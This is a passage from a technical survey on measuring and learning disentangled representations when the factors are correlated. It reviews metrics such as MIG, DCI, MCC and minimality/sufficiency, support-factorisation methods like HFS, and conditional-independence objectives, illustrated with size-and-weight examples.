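The drops are small, but each figure comes from only three training runs, and the DCI score without correlation varied by about 0.1 between runs. These are also overall scores, the kind that failed to reveal the entanglement in the earlier study. A pairwise score for the correlated factors would be more convincing.

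Recent work on diffusion models and related image generators has mostly used data with independent factors. *Steering Training Trajectories in Diffusion Representation Learning* (2026) reports recovering all the true factors of Shapes3D, and *Disentangled Representation Learning via Flow Matching* (2026) uses the same three datasets: Shapes3D, Cars3D and a synthetic version of MPI3D. We can't infer from good results on these datasets whether the models would separate size from azimuth when the two are correlated at σ = 0.2.

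Research on large pretrained encoders has concentrated on missing combinations, and much of it concerns CLIP, a model trained to match images with captions. *When and How Does CLIP Enable Domain and Compositional Generalization?* (2025) trained CLIP models on data with controlled combinations of object and style, such as clip art or sketches. Models trained on sketches of some kinds of object were sometimes worse at recognising sketches of other kinds than models trained without any sketches. Partial exposure makes style and object dependent, so this could be a similar problem, although the experiment didn't measure whether style and object shared latents.

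*Pretraining Frequency Predicts Compositional Generalization of CLIP on Real-World Tasks* (2025) searched the pretraining data for familiar objects that never occurred together, and linked success on these combinations to how often each object appeared in the data. *Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models* (2026) tested a range of existing encoders by training a linear classifier for each concept, withholding some combinations from the classifiers' training data. The encoders may have seen those combinations during pretraining, so this design can't show what correlated training data would do to an encoder.

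Slot Attention, which divides an image into objects before encoding their properties, partly addresses the failures with shape. *Successes and Limitations of Object-centric Models at Compositional Generalisation* (2024) found that it could reconstruct some withheld ranges but still did poorly on some involving shape. Researchers still dispute whether disentanglement itself helps models generalise. *TPR-Attention for Combinatorial Generalization* (2026) and *Scalable Evaluation and Neural Models for Compositional Generalization* (2025) both describe the relationship as unclear.

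## How can disentanglement be measured when the factors are dependent?

Most of the overall scores that Träuble and colleagues calculated did not reveal the entanglement in their models. Scores can also be too low for a code that separates the features perfectly. Both errors occur with the big/heavy table, in which the two judgements agree for 90% of objects. The test cases are two codes from the first section: the separate code, with latents for "big" and "heavy", and the entangled matching code, with latents for "big" and "size and weight match".

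### Three families of score

Carbonneau, Zaïdi and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Disentanglement*, review the existing scores, which fall into three families.

Intervention-based scores are computed by holding one factor fixed, letting the others vary, and checking which latents change least. For the β-VAE score, an experimenter draws pairs of examples that share the value of one factor and averages the absolute difference between their codes for each latent. A linear classifier then predicts from these averages which factor the pairs shared, and its accuracy is the score. Kim and Mnih criticise this method in *Disentangling by Factorising* and propose the FactorVAE score instead. For this score, the experimenter encodes batches of examples that share one factor's value and finds the latent that varies least within each batch, relative to its variance in the whole dataset. Each latent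 is assigned to the factor that was most often fixed when that latent varied least. The score is the share of batches in which the least-varying latent is assigned to the factor that was actually fixed.

Information-based scores use mutual information. *Isolating Sources of Disentanglement in VAEs* (2018) introduced the best known, the mutual information gap (MIG):

MIG = average over factors y of [I(z₍₁₎; y) − I(z₍₂₎; y)] / H(y)

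Here z₍₁₎ and z₍₂₎ are the latents with the most and second-most information about y, and H(y) is the entropy of y, its total uncertainty in bits.

Predictor-based scores measure how well the latents predict the factors. The separated attribute predictability score (SAP) is a gap like MIG, but for continuous factors it uses the squared correlation between latent and factor. DCI, which stands for disentanglement, completeness and informativeness, starts with a model that predicts each factor from all the latents. If Rᵢⱼ is the importance of latent i for predicting factor j, then

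pᵢⱼ = Rᵢⱼ / (sum of latent i's importances)

Dᵢ = 1 − H(pᵢ) / log d

where d is the number of factors and H(pᵢ) is the entropy of latent i's shares. Dᵢ is 1 if the latent matters for one factor only and 0 if it matters equally for all of them. Disentanglement is the average of Dᵢ, weighted by each latent's total importance. Completeness is the same calculation for each factor across the latents, and informativeness is the accuracy of the predictions.

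Research on identifiability mostly uses a simpler score, the mean correlation coefficient (MCC). It pairs each factor with a different latent, choosing the pairs that give the highest average absolute correlation, and reports that average. In *Who Guards the Guardians?*, Joshi, Saulus and colleagues (2026) found 62 papers on identifiability from 2020 to 2025, of which 25 relied on MCC, nine on R² and two on DCI. *Unsupervised Causal Abstractions Discovery* (2026) still uses all three.

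### Scores for the big/heavy table

The following values come from applying each definition to the table, using large batches for the first two scores and, for DCI, a decision tree that splits by information gain.

| Score | Separate code | Matching code |
|---|---|---|
| β-VAE | 1 | 1 |
| FactorVAE | 1 | 0.5 |
| MIG | 0.469 | 0.77 |
| SAP | 0.36 | 0.82 |
| DCI disentanglement | 1 | 0.29 |
| MCC | 1 | 0.5 |

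MIG and SAP both rank the entangled matching code above the separate code, even though the separate code is perfect. In the separate code, the size latent has the full 1 bit of information about "big", and the weight latent has 0.531 bits about it because most heavy objects are big. The gap is therefore 1 − 0.531 = 0.469. The gap for "heavy" is the same, so the MIG is 0.469. In the matching code, the second latent has no information about either feature when taken alone. The gap is therefore 1 for "big" and 0.531 for "heavy", which gives an average MIG of 0.77.

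MIG scores the matching code higher than the separate code only when size and weight agree for more than about 83% of objects. They agree for 73% of the measured household objects, so the separate code scores higher, with 0.84 against 0.58. That ranking is right, but 0.84 is still an odd score for a perfect code. In simulations with at least five features, Joshi and colleagues found that the MIG of a perfect code fell from about 0.8 to about 0.2 as the correlation between the features rose from 0 to 0.99.

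The β-VAE score fails because its classifier can identify the shared factor every time from the first latent alone, even without a latent for weight. The first latent never differs within a pair when the pairs share their size, but it sometimes differs when they share their weight.

DCI ranks the two codes correctly, but this depends on the latents being noiseless. Suppose size (log volume) and weight (log weight) correlate at 0.67, as they do for household objects, and each latent is a noisy copy of one feature, with which it correlates at 0.9. In a linear regression that predicts size, the coefficient is 0.81 for the size latent and 0.16 for the weight latent, because the weight latent helps correct for noise in the size latent. Using these coefficients as importances gives a disentanglement score of 0.35. If size and weight were uncorrelated, the score would be 1, however noisy the latents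 were.

MCC gives the perfect code full marks but is too generous to entangled ones. Joshi and colleagues consider latents that each consist of one feature plus ε times another. If the features are standardised and have a correlation of ρ, each latent correlates with its own feature at

(1 + ερ) / √(1 + ε² + 2ερ).

Suppose size and weight are scaled to unit variance, and a latent equals size plus 0.5 times weight. Its correlation with size is 0.89 when the two features are uncorrelated and 0.96 when their correlation is 0.67, although the code is the same. In the second case, a code with two identical latents, each the sum of size and weight, would have a correlation of √((1 + 0.67)/2) = 0.91 between each latent and either feature.

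For correlated features, Joshi and colleagues recommend R², the share of each feature's variance that a regression on all the latents explains. R² is robust partly because it doesn't depend on how information is arranged among the latents. Separate latents for size and weight get an R² of 1, but so does any rotation of them, so R² can't replace a measure of disentanglement.

### Minimality and sufficiency

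Almudévar and Ortega trace the problem to the requirement that a latent carry information about only one factor. In their example, a latent for banana shape can't meet this requirement because it also carries information about colour. They ask instead whether the latent adds any information about colour once the shape is known. If it adds none, all its information about colour comes through the shape.

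Their definition covers the factors y, the input x, the code z, and nuisances n, which are irrelevant properties of the input such as the background of a photograph. For a latent zⱼ that is meant to represent the factor yᵢ, they list four properties:

- Factors-invariance: I(zⱼ; other factors | yᵢ) = 0. For someone who knows an object's size, the size latent adds nothing about its weight.
- Nuisances-invariance: I(zⱼ; n | yᵢ) = 0. It adds nothing about the background either.
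- Representations-invariance: I(yᵢ; other latents | zⱼ) = 0. For someone who has the size latent, the other latents add nothing about size.
- Explicitness: I(yᵢ; x | z) = 0. For someone who has the whole code, the photograph adds nothing about size.

They then reduce the four properties to two. A latent is minimal for its factor if I(zⱼ; x | yᵢ) = 0, meaning that all the information it contains about the input is about that factor. It is sufficient if I(yᵢ; x | zⱼ) = 0, meaning that it contains all the information the input has about the factor.

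Their first theorem is that a minimal latent has the first two properties. The latent gets all its information from the input, so its information about all the factors together is at most I(zⱼ; x). For a minimal latent, I(zⱼ; x) equals I(zⱼ; yᵢ), so the latent has no extra information about the other factors once yᵢ is known. The same argument works for nuisances.

The second theorem states that a latent is sufficient if and only if the last two properties hold. Information about yᵢ can only shrink on the way from the input to the code and from the code to a single latent:

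I(yᵢ; x) ≥ I(yᵢ; z) ≥ I(yᵢ; zⱼ).

Sufficiency means that the first and last quantities are equal, so neither step loses anything. Explicitness means that the first step loses nothing, and representations-invariance means that the second step loses nothing.

Almudévar and Ortega write that a code has the four properties if and only if it is minimal and sufficient, but the first theorem goes in only one direction. Suppose that objects are red or blue and photographs show them by day or by night, with all four combinations equally common at every size. A latent could record size along with a bit that is 1 for red by day or blue by night and 0 for the other two combinations. Given the size, this latent carries no information about colour alone or time of day alone, so it has the first two properties. But it isn't minimal, because it carries information about the two in combination. Almudévar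 and Ortega recommend measuring minimality directly, partly because of such joint effects, and this example supports that.

### Estimating the two scores

In practice, codes are only partly minimal or sufficient, so Almudévar and Ortega turn each property into a fraction:

minimality of zⱼ for yᵢ = I(zⱼ; yᵢ) / I(zⱼ; x)

sufficiency of zⱼ for yᵢ = I(zⱼ; yᵢ) / I(yᵢ; x)

They take each latent's highest minimality over the factors and average over the latents, then take each factor's highest sufficiency over the latents and average over the factors. To estimate the fractions, they sort the values of each latent and each continuous factor into bins. Since the input determines both the latent and the factor, I(zⱼ; x) is the entropy of the binned latent and I(yᵢ; x) is the entropy of the factor. They therefore need only one table of counts for each pair of latent and factor.

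In the separate code for the big/heavy table, each latent has an entropy of 1 bit and shares 1 bit with its own feature, so minimality and sufficiency are both 1. They would still be 1 if the two features agreed 60% or 99% of the time. In the matching code, the second latent shares no information with either feature alone, so its minimality is 0 and the average minimality is 0.5. Sufficiency is 1 for "big" and 0.531 for "heavy", or 0.77 on average. Both scores therefore correctly rank the separate code higher.

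### How Almudévar and Ortega tested the scores

Their first experiment used artificial codes whose quality they controlled. They generated 5,000 examples with four factors, each divided into five classes. A parameter δ set how much each factor depended on its own random number rather than the other three factors' numbers, from 1 (independent factors) down to ¼ (maximal dependence). A second parameter, α, set how much each latent depended on its own factor rather than the other three, from 1 (only its own factor) down to ¼ (an equal mixture of all four).

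Each metric was tested for two properties: its score should equal 1 whenever α = 1, and it should rise with the dependence between the factors when α is fixed. With 20 bins per latent, only minimality and sufficiency consistently had both properties. MIG, SAP and the disentanglement and completeness parts of DCI fell short of 1 even for a perfect code of independent factors. FactorVAE, MIG and SAP never reached their maximum when dependence was strongest.

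Almudévar and Ortega's second requirement is open to dispute. They argue that if a latent for shape also picks up some colour, and colour nearly determines shape, then almost all the information in the latent is still about shape. Joshi and colleagues instead require that a fixed encoder's score not change with the correlation between the factors. DCI disentanglement hardly changed with δ, which Almudévar and Ortega count as a failure. The rise in MCC from 0.89 to 0.96 in the earlier example is a false positive by Joshi and colleagues' standard, but it meets the second requirement. Which requirement is better depends on the use. Someone who wants to predict size from one latent, for objects like those in the dataset, loses little if the latent also encodes some information about weight. But a designer who wants to change size alone gets the same unwanted change in weight however strongly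 the two are correlated.

In the second experiment, the factors were independent, and Almudévar and Ortega added increasing amounts of irrelevant noise to each latent, but never enough to obscure the factor's class. Only minimality fell. Sufficiency correctly stayed the same, because the latents still contained all the information about their factors.

They also trained 36 encoders on each of dSprites, MPI3D and Shapes3D, combining six architectures with six training methods. They compared the scores with two measures of usefulness while correlating one, two or three pairs of factors, or making one factor depend on all the others. The first measure was how accurately a random forest (a collection of decision trees) could predict a factor from a single latent after training on 1,000 examples. Sufficiency correlated best with this accuracy, and its rank correlation stayed stable as dependence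 grew, while the other scores' correlations dropped sharply. Only minimality correlated consistently with the second measure, robustness to interventions. Most other scores had weak or even negative correlations with robustness.

The first result is less impressive than it looks, because sufficiency itself measures how much one latent reveals about a factor. The encoders also stayed the same as the dependence changed, so the experiment doesn't show how well the scores detect entanglement caused by correlated training data.

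### What the scores need

Both scores require labels for the factors, and minimality depends on how detailed the labels are. Suppose a latent records an object's exact volume, the volumes are spread evenly over 20 bins, and the labels distinguish only big from not big. The latent then has an entropy of log₂ 20 = 4.32 bits and shares 1 bit with the label, so its minimality is 1/4.32 = 0.23. The rest of its information about volume counts as a nuisance.

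Binned scores also need enough data, because chance patterns in a small sample inflate the estimated information. With 20 bins, five classes and n examples, a latent unrelated to a factor will appear to share about 76/(2n ln 2) bits with it, which is 0.01 bits for 5,000 examples and 0.11 bits for 500. MCC has a similar problem. Joshi and colleagues found that a code of pure noise scored 0.83 when it had half as many latents as there were examples. Almudévar and Ortega add that binning becomes impractical for factors or latents with many dimensions, and that a model can't be trained directly on binned scores because they have no useful gradient.

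A more basic limit appears as one factor comes close to determining the other. The table compares the separate code with one that records size twice and ignores weight. Minimality is 1 for both codes in every row.

| Size and weight agree | Information they share (bits) | MIG, separate code | Sufficiency, separate code | Sufficiency, size recorded twice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
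| 90% | 0.531 | 0.47 | 1 | 0.77 |
| 99% | 0.919 | 0.08 | 1 | 0.96 |
| 100% | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

At 99% agreement, a code with no latent for weight gets a nearly perfect score. At 100%, the labels for size and weight are the same for every object, so the two codes produce identical data, and no score that uses only the codes and labels of observed objects can distinguish them. The same applies to the strongest dependence in the first experiment, δ = ¼, where the four factors are effectively one factor, so a score of 1 can't show that a code has separated them.

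*The Third Pillar of Causal Analysis?* (Yao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) uses conditional independence differently. It tests whether each latent depends on each factor once all the other factors are known, and counts the tests that disagree with the intended pattern, so 0 is best. For the separate code, the size latent should depend on size given weight but not on weight given size. The expected count is at most 0.1 if each test has a 5% false-alarm rate and never misses a real dependence. But if size and weight always agree, weight determines size, so the tests can't detect that the size latent depends on size.

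Several features can also jointly determine another. For example, a code with latents for volume and density loses no information by omitting weight. Joshi and colleagues tested such cases with ten factors, one of which was a function of two others, and none of the scores accounted for the fact that a code could omit that factor without losing information. The volume-and-density code would also score lower on sufficiency, because neither latent determines weight by itself.

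### Robustness to interventions

Another approach is to define disentanglement by what happens when someone changes a feature, so that the definition doesn't depend on which combinations of features are common. Suter, Miladinović and colleagues (2018), in *Robustly Disentangled Causal Mechanisms*, make the usual assumption that no factor causes another. In their example, shape and colour are dependent because a 3D printer can make certain shapes only in certain colours, but in principle one can change either without affecting the other.

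Suter and colleagues test a latent by fixing its own factor at some value and calculating the latent's average. They then also force another factor to a chosen value and measure how far the average moves. In the big/heavy example, setting an object's size to "big" doesn't affect its weight, so half of the resulting objects are heavy. The size latent is at "big" for all of them, and forcing them to be light doesn't change it. The latent for "size and weight match" averages 0.5, which falls to 0 when the objects are also forced to be light. By this measure, the separate code would be disentangled and the matching code entangled, whatever the correlation between size and weight in the data.

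Their score can be computed without an intervention if the labels cover all the factors, by reweighting the observed objects so that the features become independent. In the big/heavy table, each big, light object would count five times as much, because such objects make up 5% of the data and would have to make up 25%. In a sample of 200 objects, about ten would have to represent that 25%. If there were none, reweighting would be impossible, but an experimenter could still build a big, light object and encode it.

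Some features are hard to change separately even by experiment. *Towards a Unified Representation Evaluation Framework Beyond Downstream Tasks* (2025) gives the example of a dog's colour and breed, and argues that the desirable amount of disentanglement depends on the features and the use. Its method trains a small model to predict one factor from the code, transforms the input to change another factor, and measures how much worse the predictions become.

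*Compositional Generalization via Forced Rendering of Disentangled Latents* (2025) uses a geometric score instead. The score compares the direction in which the whole code moves when one factor changes with the direction in which it moves when another factor changes. It is averaged over a grid of factor values and equals 1 if the directions are always at right angles. Because the grid covers all combinations equally, correlation in the data has no effect. However, the score doesn't measure whether each latent has its own meaning. The principal components of size and weight are a rotation of the two features, so they also score 1.

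### Symmetries

In *Towards a Definition of Disentangled Representations* (2018), Irina Higgins and colleagues define disentanglement without using probabilities. They start from transformations of the world that leave some of its properties unchanged. These transformations form a group, which means that one can combine any two of them and undo each one. If the group splits into independent subgroups, such as changes of position and changes of colour, a code is disentangled when it splits in the same way, so that each subgroup changes only its own part of the code.

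For size and weight, one subgroup could multiply an object's volume at constant weight, and the other could multiply its weight at constant volume. A code with separate latents for size and weight is disentangled with respect to these subgroups. But one could equally choose two other independent subgroups, one that changes volume at constant density and one that changes density at constant volume. With respect to these, the disentangled code has separate latents for volume and density.

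Even the matching code can qualify if the basic changes are switching both features, which turns a small, light object into a big, heavy one, and switching only weight. The first changes only the latent for "big", and the second changes only the latent for "match". The definition therefore doesn't determine whether size should be paired with weight, density or "match" until someone decides which changes to treat as basic.

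## What can take the place of independence?

If size and weight are dependent, latents that accurately record each one must be dependent too, so separating them requires an assumption other than independence. A useful assumption would be true of the code with one latent per feature and false of entangled codes. When features are dependent, independence is false of the right code and true of infinitely many wrong ones. The alternatives below are all true of the right code in at least some conditions, but they differ in how many wrong codes they exclude and how much extra data they need.

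### All combinations can occur

The mildest alternative restricts only the support. The support is factorised if every value of one feature can occur with every value of the others:

S(z₁, …, z_k) = S(z₁) × … × S(z_k)

Here S is the support, and the product on the right contains all combinations of the separate values. Independence implies a factorised support, but the reverse isn't true. In the big/heavy table, the two features have a correlation of 0.8, but their support is still factorised because some objects are big and light, such as beach balls, and others are small and heavy, such as lead fishing weights.

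Wang and Jordan (2021), in *Desiderata for Representation Learning*, derive this condition from causality. They argue that the support of one variable can depend on another only if one affects the other or a common cause rules out some of their combinations. They therefore prove that disentangled latents, which don't affect one another, must have a factorised support if positivity holds, meaning that a common cause can make a value rarer but not impossible. In the earlier example of furniture and cutlery, the kind of object made size and weight dependent, but 5.3% of the furniture was still small, so positivity held.

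Positivity fails for size and weight when they vary over a wide range. No object of 100 litres weighs a gram, since even the helium in a balloon of that size weighs about 17 g. If densities run from 0.02 kg per litre (polystyrene foam) to 20 kg per litre (roughly tungsten), a ratio of 1,000, then all combinations of size and weight are possible only if the ratio of the largest to the smallest volume, times the same ratio for weight, is at most 1,000. A collection with volumes from 0.1 to 3.2 litres and weights from 63 g to 2 kg just about qualifies, provided it includes materials as light as foam and as dense as tungsten. A collection that runs from grains of sand to aircraft carriers far exceeds this limit. Volume and density would be a better pair for such a collection, because large and small objects can be made of many of the same materials.

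### Which codes the support rules out

When features have clear upper and lower limits, requiring a factorised support excludes many codes that mix them. Suppose size and weight are each scaled to run from −1 to 1, and their joint support is a square. If the latents are the rescaled sum and difference of the two features, the square is rotated by 45 degrees into a diamond. The highest value of the first latent then occurs with only one value of the second, so the support is no longer factorised.

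If the factors' support is a box with finite sides, the latents are an invertible linear function of the factors, and the latents' support is also a box with sides parallel to the axes, then each latent is a rescaled copy of a different factor. This is because changing one factor moves a point parallel to an edge of the factors' box. The linear map sends edges to edges, and every edge of the latents' box is parallel to an axis, so only one latent changes. The result holds however correlated the factors are, as long as all corners of the box remain in the support. The sides must be finite, though. If size and weight follow a bell curve, every combination of them is possible, and this is still true after any rotation, so the support can't distinguish the factors from rotated mixtures of them.

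The result doesn't extend to non-linear codes, although Wang and Jordan originally claimed that it did. Their theorem stated that, among representations with bounded support that contain the same information, the one with a factorised support is unique up to reordering the latents and transforming each one separately. Ghosh, Gresele and colleagues (2022), in *On Pitfalls of Identifiability in Unsupervised Learning*, gave a counterexample based on the twisted square of Hyvärinen and Pajunen. On a square running from −1 to 1 along each axis, each point at a distance r < c from the centre turns by an angle of a(r − c). The support remains the same square, but with their values of a = 3.6 and c = 0.9, the point (0.45, 0) moves to about (−0.02, −0.45), so the second latent now encodes what was the first factor.

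A factorised support is in one respect a weaker guide than independence. The twist keeps evenly spread factors independent only if it preserves areas, but any continuous one-to-one map of the square onto itself preserves the support. Requiring only a factorised support therefore allows the right code for dependent features, but also many more wrong ones. With yes-or-no features, the matching code from the first section is a wrong code whose support is factorised, because all four combinations of "big" and "size and weight match" occur.

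In a February 2022 revision, Wang and Jordan added an assumption to their theorem. Ghosh and colleagues point out that the assumption restricts how two alternative representations relate to each other, whereas assumptions in such theorems usually restrict how the data arise. They find it unclear what the assumption means for real data or how to test it.

### Training with a Hausdorff penalty

Roth, Ibrahim and colleagues (2022), in *Disentanglement of Correlated Factors via Hausdorff Factorized Support*, turned the condition into a training objective, HFS. They measure how far the actual support S is from S×, the set of all combinations of the latents' separate values, using the Hausdorff distance:

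d(S, S×) = max over z in S× of (min over z′ in S of ‖z − z′‖)

The distance is the largest gap between any combination in S× and its nearest code in S. It is 0 for the square above and 1 for the diamond, because each corner of the square around the diamond is one unit from the diamond's nearest edge.

In practice the training procedure estimates this distance from small batches of inputs:

1. Encode a batch of b inputs.
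2. For each pair of latents, form all b² combinations of a value of the first latent and a value of the second.
3. Find the distance from each combination to the nearest actual code, looking only at those two latents, and keep the largest distance.
4. Add up the results for all pairs of latents, multiply the total by a weight γ, and add it to the reconstruction error.

Without the reconstruction error, the encoder could reduce the penalty to zero by giving every input the same code. Roth and colleagues work with pairs of latents because a dataset of realistic size can't contain every combination of many factors. One can use HFS alone or add it to an existing method such as the β-VAE.

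The penalty depends on which combinations appear in each batch. In the big/heavy table, the two rare combinations each make up 5% of objects, so a batch of 64 has a 93% chance of containing both. If size and weight agreed for 99% of objects, the chance would be only 7%. The code with separate latents would then incur a penalty in most batches, even though its support is factorised in the full population. The matching code would incur one in only about 40% of batches, because in a batch with neither rare combination every object matches, so the latent for "match" takes only one value. The penalty would therefore favour the entangled code.

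Roth and colleagues trained more than 20,000 models on Shapes3D, dSprites and MPI3D. They used the correlation formula of Träuble and colleagues but also correlated several pairs of factors at once, or one factor with all the others. They then measured DCI disentanglement on uncorrelated test images. The table gives median scores out of 100 for Shapes3D, from at least ten random starts.

| Method | No correlation | One pair, σ = 0.1 | Two pairs, σ = 0.1 | Three pairs, σ = 0.1 | One factor with all others, σ = 0.2 |
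|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| β-VAE | 70.7 | 71.6 | 55.6 | 37.1 | 38.0 |
| HFS alone | 78.3 | 77.8 | 56.0 | 47.5 | 46.2 |
| β-VAE with HFS | 91.2 | 80.9 | 67.6 | 47.9 | 63.5 |
| β-TCVAE | 77.1 | 71.1 | 63.8 | 47.3 | 49.9 |
| β-TCVAE with HFS | 85.7 | 75.2 | 68.3 | 51.6 | 61.5 |

Adding HFS raised the score in every column, and also on the harder datasets. With one correlated pair in dSprites, the β-VAE scored 9.5 without HFS and 19.7 with it. On MPI3D, the best settings used HFS as the only penalty.

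But HFS didn't always make the β-VAE less sensitive to correlation. With three correlated pairs, the β-VAE lost 47.5% of its uncorrelated score with or without HFS, so part of the benefit of HFS seems to have nothing to do with dependence. HFS helped more when one factor was correlated with all the others, reducing the loss from 46% to 30%. At σ = 0.1, the support is also factorised only in theory, because a combination of opposite extremes is about 10²² times less likely than one of matching values, and no dataset would contain such an image.

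HFS also made the codes more useful for later tasks. Roth and colleagues trained classifiers to predict the factors from the codes of a β-VAE with and without HFS. On uncorrelated data, the relative improvement from HFS grew from 4% to 45% as they reduced the number of labelled examples. They also found that the Hausdorff distance on the training data tracked the disentanglement scores, though less closely under strong correlation. The distance could therefore help people choose between models when they have no labels.

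### When the corners matter more than the correlation

Some networks keep dependent features apart without any penalty on the support. In *Range, not Independence, Drives Modularity in Biologically Inspired Representations*, Dorrell, Hsu and colleagues (2024) study networks whose units, like neurons, can't have negative activity and use energy when active. They ask when the network that uses the least energy is modular, meaning that each unit depends on only one factor.

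A unit that adds up size and weight, each measured from its average, needs a constant large enough to keep its activity from falling below zero for any object. If small, light objects exist, both features reach their minimum together, and the constant has to cover the sum of the two minimums. In the simplest case, with uncorrelated features, the extra energy depends on the square of this constant. The square of a sum is greater than the sum of the squares, so two separate units use less energy. But if no object is both very small and very light, a smaller constant is enough, and the mixed unit can use less energy than two separate ones.

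Dorrell and colleagues make this exact for a linear autoencoder that reconstructs the factors perfectly while minimising the squared sizes of its activities and weights. For two factors s₁ and s₂ with mean zero, let a and b be the distances from the mean to their lowest values, and let c be their covariance. They choose the sign of each factor so that its lowest value is no further from the mean than its highest. The best representation is modular if and only if, for all non-zero weights w₁ and w₂,

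(min over objects of w₁s₁ + w₂s₂)² + 2w₁w₂c > w₁²a² + w₂²b².

In the big/heavy table, a and b are both 0.5 and c is 0.20. For the difference between size and weight (w₁ = 1, w₂ = −1), the lowest value is −1, for small, heavy objects. The left side is 1 − 0.4 = 0.6 and the right side is 0.5, so the condition holds. It also holds for all other mixtures, and would still hold if size and weight agreed for 99% of objects. If we remove all small, heavy objects, however, the left side becomes negative and the optimal network mixes the two features. A few small, heavy objects, such as fishing weights, can therefore determine whether size and weight get separate units.

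The support doesn't have to be a perfect rectangle. Suppose size and weight each run from −1 to 1, and the collection lacks objects in one corner, such as very small, heavy ones. If the features are uncorrelated, a straight diagonal cut can remove up to 29% of each of the two sides that meet at that corner before mixing the features becomes more efficient than keeping them separate. If their correlation is 0.67 and each has the variance of a uniform distribution over its range, the limit is 22%. Correlation therefore matters, but much less than losing a corner.

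Experiments with more complicated networks showed similar patterns. In one task, a network received an image with a single lit pixel and had to report which region the pixel was in and where within that region. Dorrell and colleagues made the two answers dependent in different ways while tracking the total correlation. Removing corners from the set of combinations mixed the features in the hidden units much more than correlations of the same strength that kept the corners. Removing combinations from the middle caused little mixing. They found the same ordering in an image autoencoder that limits each latent to a set of discrete values.

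They also use the theory to explain two conflicting experiments on grid cells, neurons that encode an animal's position. In one experiment, the cells kept encoding position alone after the animals learned where rewards were. In the other, their firing patterns shifted towards the rewards. Reward and position were dependent in both, but rewards could appear anywhere only in the first, because the animals spent part of the time searching for randomly placed ones. In simulations, networks kept position and reward in separate units as long as some rooms had randomly placed rewards, and mixed them when every room had rewards in fixed places.

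Another simulation shows how dependence can make a separate representation look entangled. A network tracked three objects whose positions were correlated, and each of its units encoded one object. When Dorrell and colleagues compared the units with the positions of only two objects, the units for the third seemed to encode a mixture of those two. In the same way, a latent for density could look like a mixture of size and weight to a researcher who hadn't thought of density.

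The theorem addresses a narrower problem than disentanglement. Its network receives the factors themselves and only has to arrange them, so the theorem doesn't explain how a network would find size and weight in photographs. It also assumes perfect reconstruction, which is why a single object can matter so much. Dorrell and colleagues show that networks ignore very rare combinations when they can trade some accuracy for lower energy use. In that case, the one lead fishing weight in a huge collection might have no effect.

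### Swapping latents between images

A factorised support also implies that one can take some latents from one image and the rest from another and get a code for a possible image. *Disentangled Representation Learning via Modular Compositional Bias* trains an encoder to make such combinations work. Each training step encodes two images into ten latents each. It takes a random subset of the latents from the first image and the remaining ones from the second, and decodes the combined code into a new image. Two penalties then adjust the encoder:

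- **Realism.** A separate image generator, already trained on the same dataset and then frozen, estimates how the new image should change to become more probable.
- **Consistency.** The encoder encodes the new image again. The result should be closer to the combined code than to the codes of other images.

The second penalty prevents the encoder from producing realistic images that ignore the combined code. In a test on Shapes3D without correlation, it made the larger difference:

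| Penalties in addition to reconstruction | DCI score |
|---|---|
| None | 0.175 |
| Realism | 0.224 |
| Consistency | 0.597 |
| Both | 0.887 |

The paper argues that its objective doesn't penalise correlation, because it depends only on whether combinations are valid. This is doubtful for the realism penalty, because the image generator learned how common combinations are as well as which ones are possible. In the bell curve for household objects, size and weight have a correlation of 0.67. If we give a new object one object's size and another's weight, its log-probability is on average 0.81 nats lower than a real object's. If we instead combine one object's size with another's value for "heavy for its size by household standards", which is independent of size, the average is the same as for real objects. A perfect realism penalty would therefore favour the entangled code with independent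 latents, for much the same reason as the fixed prior of a variational autoencoder does.

Yet the scores reported earlier barely fell under correlation, from a DCI score of 0.837 without it to 0.801 with three correlated pairs. The correlation was also much stronger than the paper's wording suggests. The text refers to "0.1 correlation", but the results table lists 0.1 as the value of σ. In the benchmark of Roth and colleagues, which the paper follows, σ = 0.1 means a correlation of about 0.94.

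This looks like a large improvement on the β-VAE with HFS, which fell from 91.2 to 47.9 on Shapes3D with three correlated pairs. But the newer method also uses a more powerful decoder and gives each latent several numbers, so the swapping may not explain all of the difference. The comparison is fair only if both groups correlated the same factors and tested on uncorrelated images. In addition, the uncorrelated score of 0.837 is an average of ten runs reported elsewhere in the paper, while the text describes three runs for the correlation experiment.

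If the result holds up, the consistency penalty is a plausible explanation, since it doesn't depend directly on how common a combination is. The image generator may also score unfamiliar combinations higher than a perfect estimate of the training distribution would. Training the same models on correlated data with only one of the two penalties could distinguish these explanations.

The method has no theoretical guarantee, and it depends on choosing the right swapping rule. To separate properties such as size and colour, the rule must replace each latent only with the corresponding latent of the other image. With a rule designed for separating whole objects, the DCI score on Shapes3D fell from 0.887 to 0.127.

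### Independence once a feature is known

With labels, one can target the entangled codes more directly. Funke, Vicol and colleagues (2021), in *Disentanglement and Generalization Under Correlation Shifts*, train latents z₁ and z₂ to predict labelled features s₁ and s₂, and require the latents to be independent once either feature is known:

I(z₁; z₂ | s₁) = 0 and I(z₁; z₂ | s₂) = 0

Separate latents for size and weight meet both conditions, however strongly the features are correlated. The matching code meets the first condition but not the second. Among heavy objects, the big ones match and the small ones don't, so the latent for "big" determines the latent for "match".

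Funke and colleagues show why labels alone aren't enough by working through a case with two features, each with its own noisy reading. The features each have variance 1 and have a correlation of 0.8 in training. They compare three objectives: predicting the features as accurately as possible with no constraint on the latents, with independent latents, and with latents that meet the two conditions above.

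| Objective | Weight on own reading, other reading | Variance explained, correlation 0.8 | Variance explained, correlation 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction only | 0.81, 0.14 | 91.9% | 87.6% |
| Prediction with independent latents | 1.07, −0.46 | 69.8% | 65.0% |
| Prediction with conditionally independent latents | 1, 0 | 90.9% | 90.9% |

(The paper gives the noise variance as 0.01, but these results correspond to 0.1.)

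A model trained only to predict size also uses the weight reading, because a heavy object is probably big and this helps correct for noise. The correction becomes harmful when the correlation disappears. Forcing the latents to be independent is even worse, as the bound in the earlier section suggests. Enforcing conditional independence removes the correction, which lowers performance by one percentage point on the original data but raises it by more than three when the correlation disappears.

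With the correlation of 0.67 for household objects and the same noise, prediction alone would explain 91.4% of the variance on similar objects and 89.7% on uncorrelated ones. The conditional objective would explain 90.9% on both. The benefit of the conditional objective is therefore small unless the correlation is strong or the readings are noisy enough for the correction to matter.

For neural networks, Funke and colleagues enforce conditional independence by shuffling latents. They take all examples in a batch with the same value of one feature, such as all the big objects, and combine each one's size latent with the other latents of a random big object. They train a second network to distinguish the shuffled codes from the real ones, and train the encoder to make the two indistinguishable. They repeat this for each value of each feature, so the amount of computation grows with the number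 of features and values.

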